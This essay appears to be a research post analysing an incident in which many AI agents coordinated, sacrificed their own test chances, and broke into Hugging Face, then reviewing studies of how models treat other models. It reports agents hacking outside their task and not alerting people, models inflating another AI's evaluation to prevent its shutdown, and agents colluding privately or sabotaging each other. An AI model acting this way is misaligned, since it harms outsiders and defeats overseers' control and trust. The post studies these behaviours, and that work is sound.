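The list doesn't include hostility towards Hugging Face or people. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The AI analysts also ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident. LessWrong readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to this, and one quoted a footnote in which METR describes an AI analyst that failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. If models are lenient towards their own kind, they are poorly suited to judging each other's motives.

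On these figures, most agents joined at least partly because they wanted to pass their own test. But they also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and METR didn't notice any of them free-riding. In Li and Shirado's public goods games, by contrast, OpenAI's o1 did well by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions.

Some agents went further and risked failing their own test to get information for the others. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left. One volunteer got permission for an experiment on the condition that it accepted "permadeath". The word overstates the sacrifice. The agent risked its chance of passing, but its run would have ended anyway once it submitted an answer or used up its budget.

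Another agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget but that going ahead was fairer. It seems to have agreed, though METR could not confirm that it followed through. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it thought the group would learn too little to justify the risk to its result.

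### Why agents gave up their own chances

Altruism is the most obvious explanation. In METR's paraphrase, one agent reasoned that its experiment would be altruistic, since its peers would see the results and it would not. If that was its real reason, a very small amount of altruism could have been enough to motivate it.

Suppose an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, or three extra passes on average. An agent with a 30% chance of passing should sacrifice that chance if it values another agent's pass at more than a tenth of its own. An agent that thinks it has only a 1% chance left needs to value another's pass at just over 1/300 of its own. Several of the agents that took these risks believed their own chances were about that low, because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe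 already near zero."

A second explanation, which Cassel and colleagues suggest, is that the agents may have identified with the whole group, in which case helping it was closer to self-interest than to altruism. The agents often wrote "we", but this is weak evidence, because they also used it to refer to a single run. The agent that thought its utility was near zero weighed the benefit to the "team" against "our chance", meaning its own chance, so it evidently distinguished itself from the group. Another agent wrote that it should obey the collective, which could express a shared identity but sounds at least as much like following orders.

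King (2026) argues in *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* that even selfish agents could have reason to join a plan that sacrifices some of them. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of passing alone. If five of them give up their chances for an experiment, the other 95 will each have a 30% chance. Before anyone knows who the five will be, each agent's chance of passing under this plan is 0.95 × 30% = 28.5%, so all 100 should want to commit to it.

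The agreement is hard to explain after the selection, when one of the chosen five gets nothing by keeping it and has at least a 10% chance by backing out. The agents had no way to bind each other, and the recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose instead of drawing lots. King suggested that training might have produced agents that keep such agreements anyway. A commenter replied that many common training methods tend to produce agents that consider only what their choices will cause from now on, and that such agents would back out. King accepted this and now finds the sacrifices "a bit mysterious".

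*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a LessWrong post whose author calls the idea bold, proposes a different role for training. It suggests that OpenAI trained groups of agents on a shared reward, such as the number of correct answers the group submitted. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a hard problem, so the group can expect one correct answer. If one agent gives up its own answer to explore, and what it learns raises the other four agents' chances to 40% each, the group can expect 1.6 correct answers. Training would reinforce the sacrifice because the agent that made it also receives the larger reward. The agent might then keep making such sacrifices in a later test without a shared reward.

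The post compares this to how natural selection can favour animals that die to save enough of their relatives. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains agents to communicate on shared tasks and that, probably as a result, some agents began collaborating without permission during training. OpenAI does not say there that the agents shared a reward. A commenter offers a simpler possibility, that agents trained to follow a coordinator's instructions will sacrifice themselves when told to. Sacrifices should then depend on instructions and pressure, whereas if shared rewards explain them, they should depend on how much the group would gain. METR's report contains examples of both.

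An explanation based on training doesn't rule out altruism. Parents really do love their children, even though natural selection explains why. Similarly, training on shared rewards might have produced agents that care about their peers, or agents that merely have a habit of helping. To tell which, researchers could give agents a good chance of passing their own test, and vary who would benefit from a sacrifice, whether a coordinator asks for it, and whether the agents have ever shared a reward.

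### How models treat other models

Cassel and colleagues ran more controlled experiments on what they call welfare regard, a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They tested five models, each from a different developer, in seven settings. On average, Claude Opus 4.8's behavior fit this description 38% of the time, and the other models' behavior did so between 27% and 32% of the time.

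The averages hide large differences between settings. In one, the model managed another agent while an automated reviewer insulted that agent's work. In three others, it could give up computing jobs, software-testing capacity or part of a purchasing budget so that another agent could do its own work. In a fifth, it monitored conversations and could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so would leave about 30 other conversations unchecked.

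| Model | Comforts an insulted agent | Share of its own jobs given up | Gives testing capacity | Gives up a purchase | Steps in against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 19% | 36% | 26% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 23% | 95% | 3% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 16% | 86% | 8% | 62% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1% | 34% | 88% | 19% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 18% | 98% | 4% | 56% |

Grok almost never comforted an insulted agent when it was that agent's manager, but nearly always stepped in when it was the monitor. GPT-5.5 gave away testing capacity in 95% of sessions but purchasing funds in only 3%, although in both cases a fairly small loss would have let the other agent complete everything on its list. One difference is that the purchasing prompt included an instruction to complete the assigned task "end to end". Claude gave away testing capacity almost every time when its prompt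 made it responsible for everyone's results, but almost never when it was responsible only for its own service.

In one of the remaining two settings, models saw another agent struggling on a shared forum. In the other, they designed experiments that might be unpleasant for the model they were testing. Claude often protected its experimental subjects, for instance by giving them a way to stop, and was more likely to do so when the subject was a larger model.

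Claude and Gemini treated models from their own families better than other models. Claude showed regard for the welfare of other Claude models 48% of the time, compared with 36% for models from other families. Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families. Cassel and colleagues report no overall bias for or against their own families in GPT-5.5 or Kimi.

In the purchasing experiment, some of the other agents also had false names. Claude gave up a purchase in 55% of sessions when the prompt named the other agent as Claude, and in 21% when the prompt named it as GPT-5.5. The other agent's actual model made almost no difference, so Claude was responding to the name rather than the agent's behavior.

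Claude's reasoning sometimes supports the idea of a wider self. In one session it shared its testing capacity because both agents were "effectively me". In another it refused the same kind of request, writing that appeals to their shared identity "erodes role boundaries". In a 40-session repeat of that experiment, Claude cited the other agent's identity as an influence in 14 sessions and shared in all 14. In an initial experiment where Claude acted as a monitor, it intervened much more often for agents with its own name, but the difference nearly disappeared in a larger repeat.

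Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured only apparent welfare regard. A model might comfort another agent because it has learned to respond that way to distressed writing, or because people expect managers to be kind. Some of the agents had instructions to express distress. Sharing testing capacity may simply have been efficient, since the other agent could do eight times as much with it. But some of the results are what we would expect from real concern. Claude helped more when another agent expressed more distress. As a monitor, it always stepped in when doing so left at most one other conversation unchecked, but only 18% of the time when doing so left 200 unchecked.

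Concern for another AI can also bring a model into conflict with people. Cassel and colleagues cite an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which all eight models tested acted to protect another AI from shutdown, for instance by inflating its evaluation. An agent trained to accept its own shutdown might still resist another AI's.

### Loyalty in human wars

People also fight for others at great risk to themselves. In 2011, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries and found that frontline fighters felt as closely bonded to their battalions as to their own families. The researchers describe this bond as a fusion of personal and group identity, which resembles the idea of a wider self. A purely selfish person would have had good reason to let others fight, since a new government would benefit everyone.

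The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2007. They simulated small groups whose members inherited a tendency to be altruistic or selfish towards their group, and tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Altruists made themselves worse off by helping their group, and hostile members lost the benefits of dealing peacefully with other groups. Neither altruism nor hostility did well alone, but they could spread together because members with both traits, whom Choi and Bowles call parochial altruists, fought for their group, and groups with more fighters tended to win.

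The simulated populations usually ended up in one of two conditions. Either parochial altruists and wars were both common, or most people were selfish but tolerant and the groups lived in peace. If selfishness were the main cause of war, we would expect the opposite.

The simulation shows only that human loyalty could have evolved in this way. This explanation requires that early humans fought often enough for the benefits of victory to outweigh the disadvantages of altruism, and anthropologists disagree about whether they did. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal attacks in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Lone individuals carried out more than half of them, and almost two thirds resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal quarrels. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most were homicides and only a minority were acts of war. But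 recent foragers may differ from ancient ones, so the study doesn't settle how common war was when these traits would have evolved.

Psychologists have also questioned whether loyalty and hostility go together. In an experiment published in 2008, Nir Halevy and colleagues let people contribute money either to help only their own group or to help their group and hurt another. Nearly all the money people contributed went to the harmless option. Loyalty to a group therefore doesn't automatically make people want to harm outsiders.

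### Harm to outsiders

The participants in Halevy's experiment could help their group without doing harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face thought that breaking in would help their group, and most went ahead despite the harm to outsiders. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One carried on partly because its task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR found between three and six agents that considered telling people what was happening, but none that did so.

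AI agents can be generous towards each other and still harm outsiders, without being hostile to them, if they care about their group and give too little weight to everyone else. For the reasons Fearon gives, a loyal group may also fail to reach a bargain with people, just as a selfish individual may. Making AI agents less selfish would therefore not be enough to prevent conflict. It also matters whose interests they care about and whether they respect limits on what they may do for their group.

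The break-in is good evidence that this combination can occur, but weak evidence of how often it will. Many of the 700 agents shared the same weights and read the same messages, so they were not independent cases. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model, which METR could not test, and METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The test also required the agents to hack software and included impossible tasks for many of them, so agents doing ordinary office work might behave quite differently.

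Agents are also not always loyal to one another. Cassel and colleagues mention an Anthropic report from August 2026 in which groups of Claude agents colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted.
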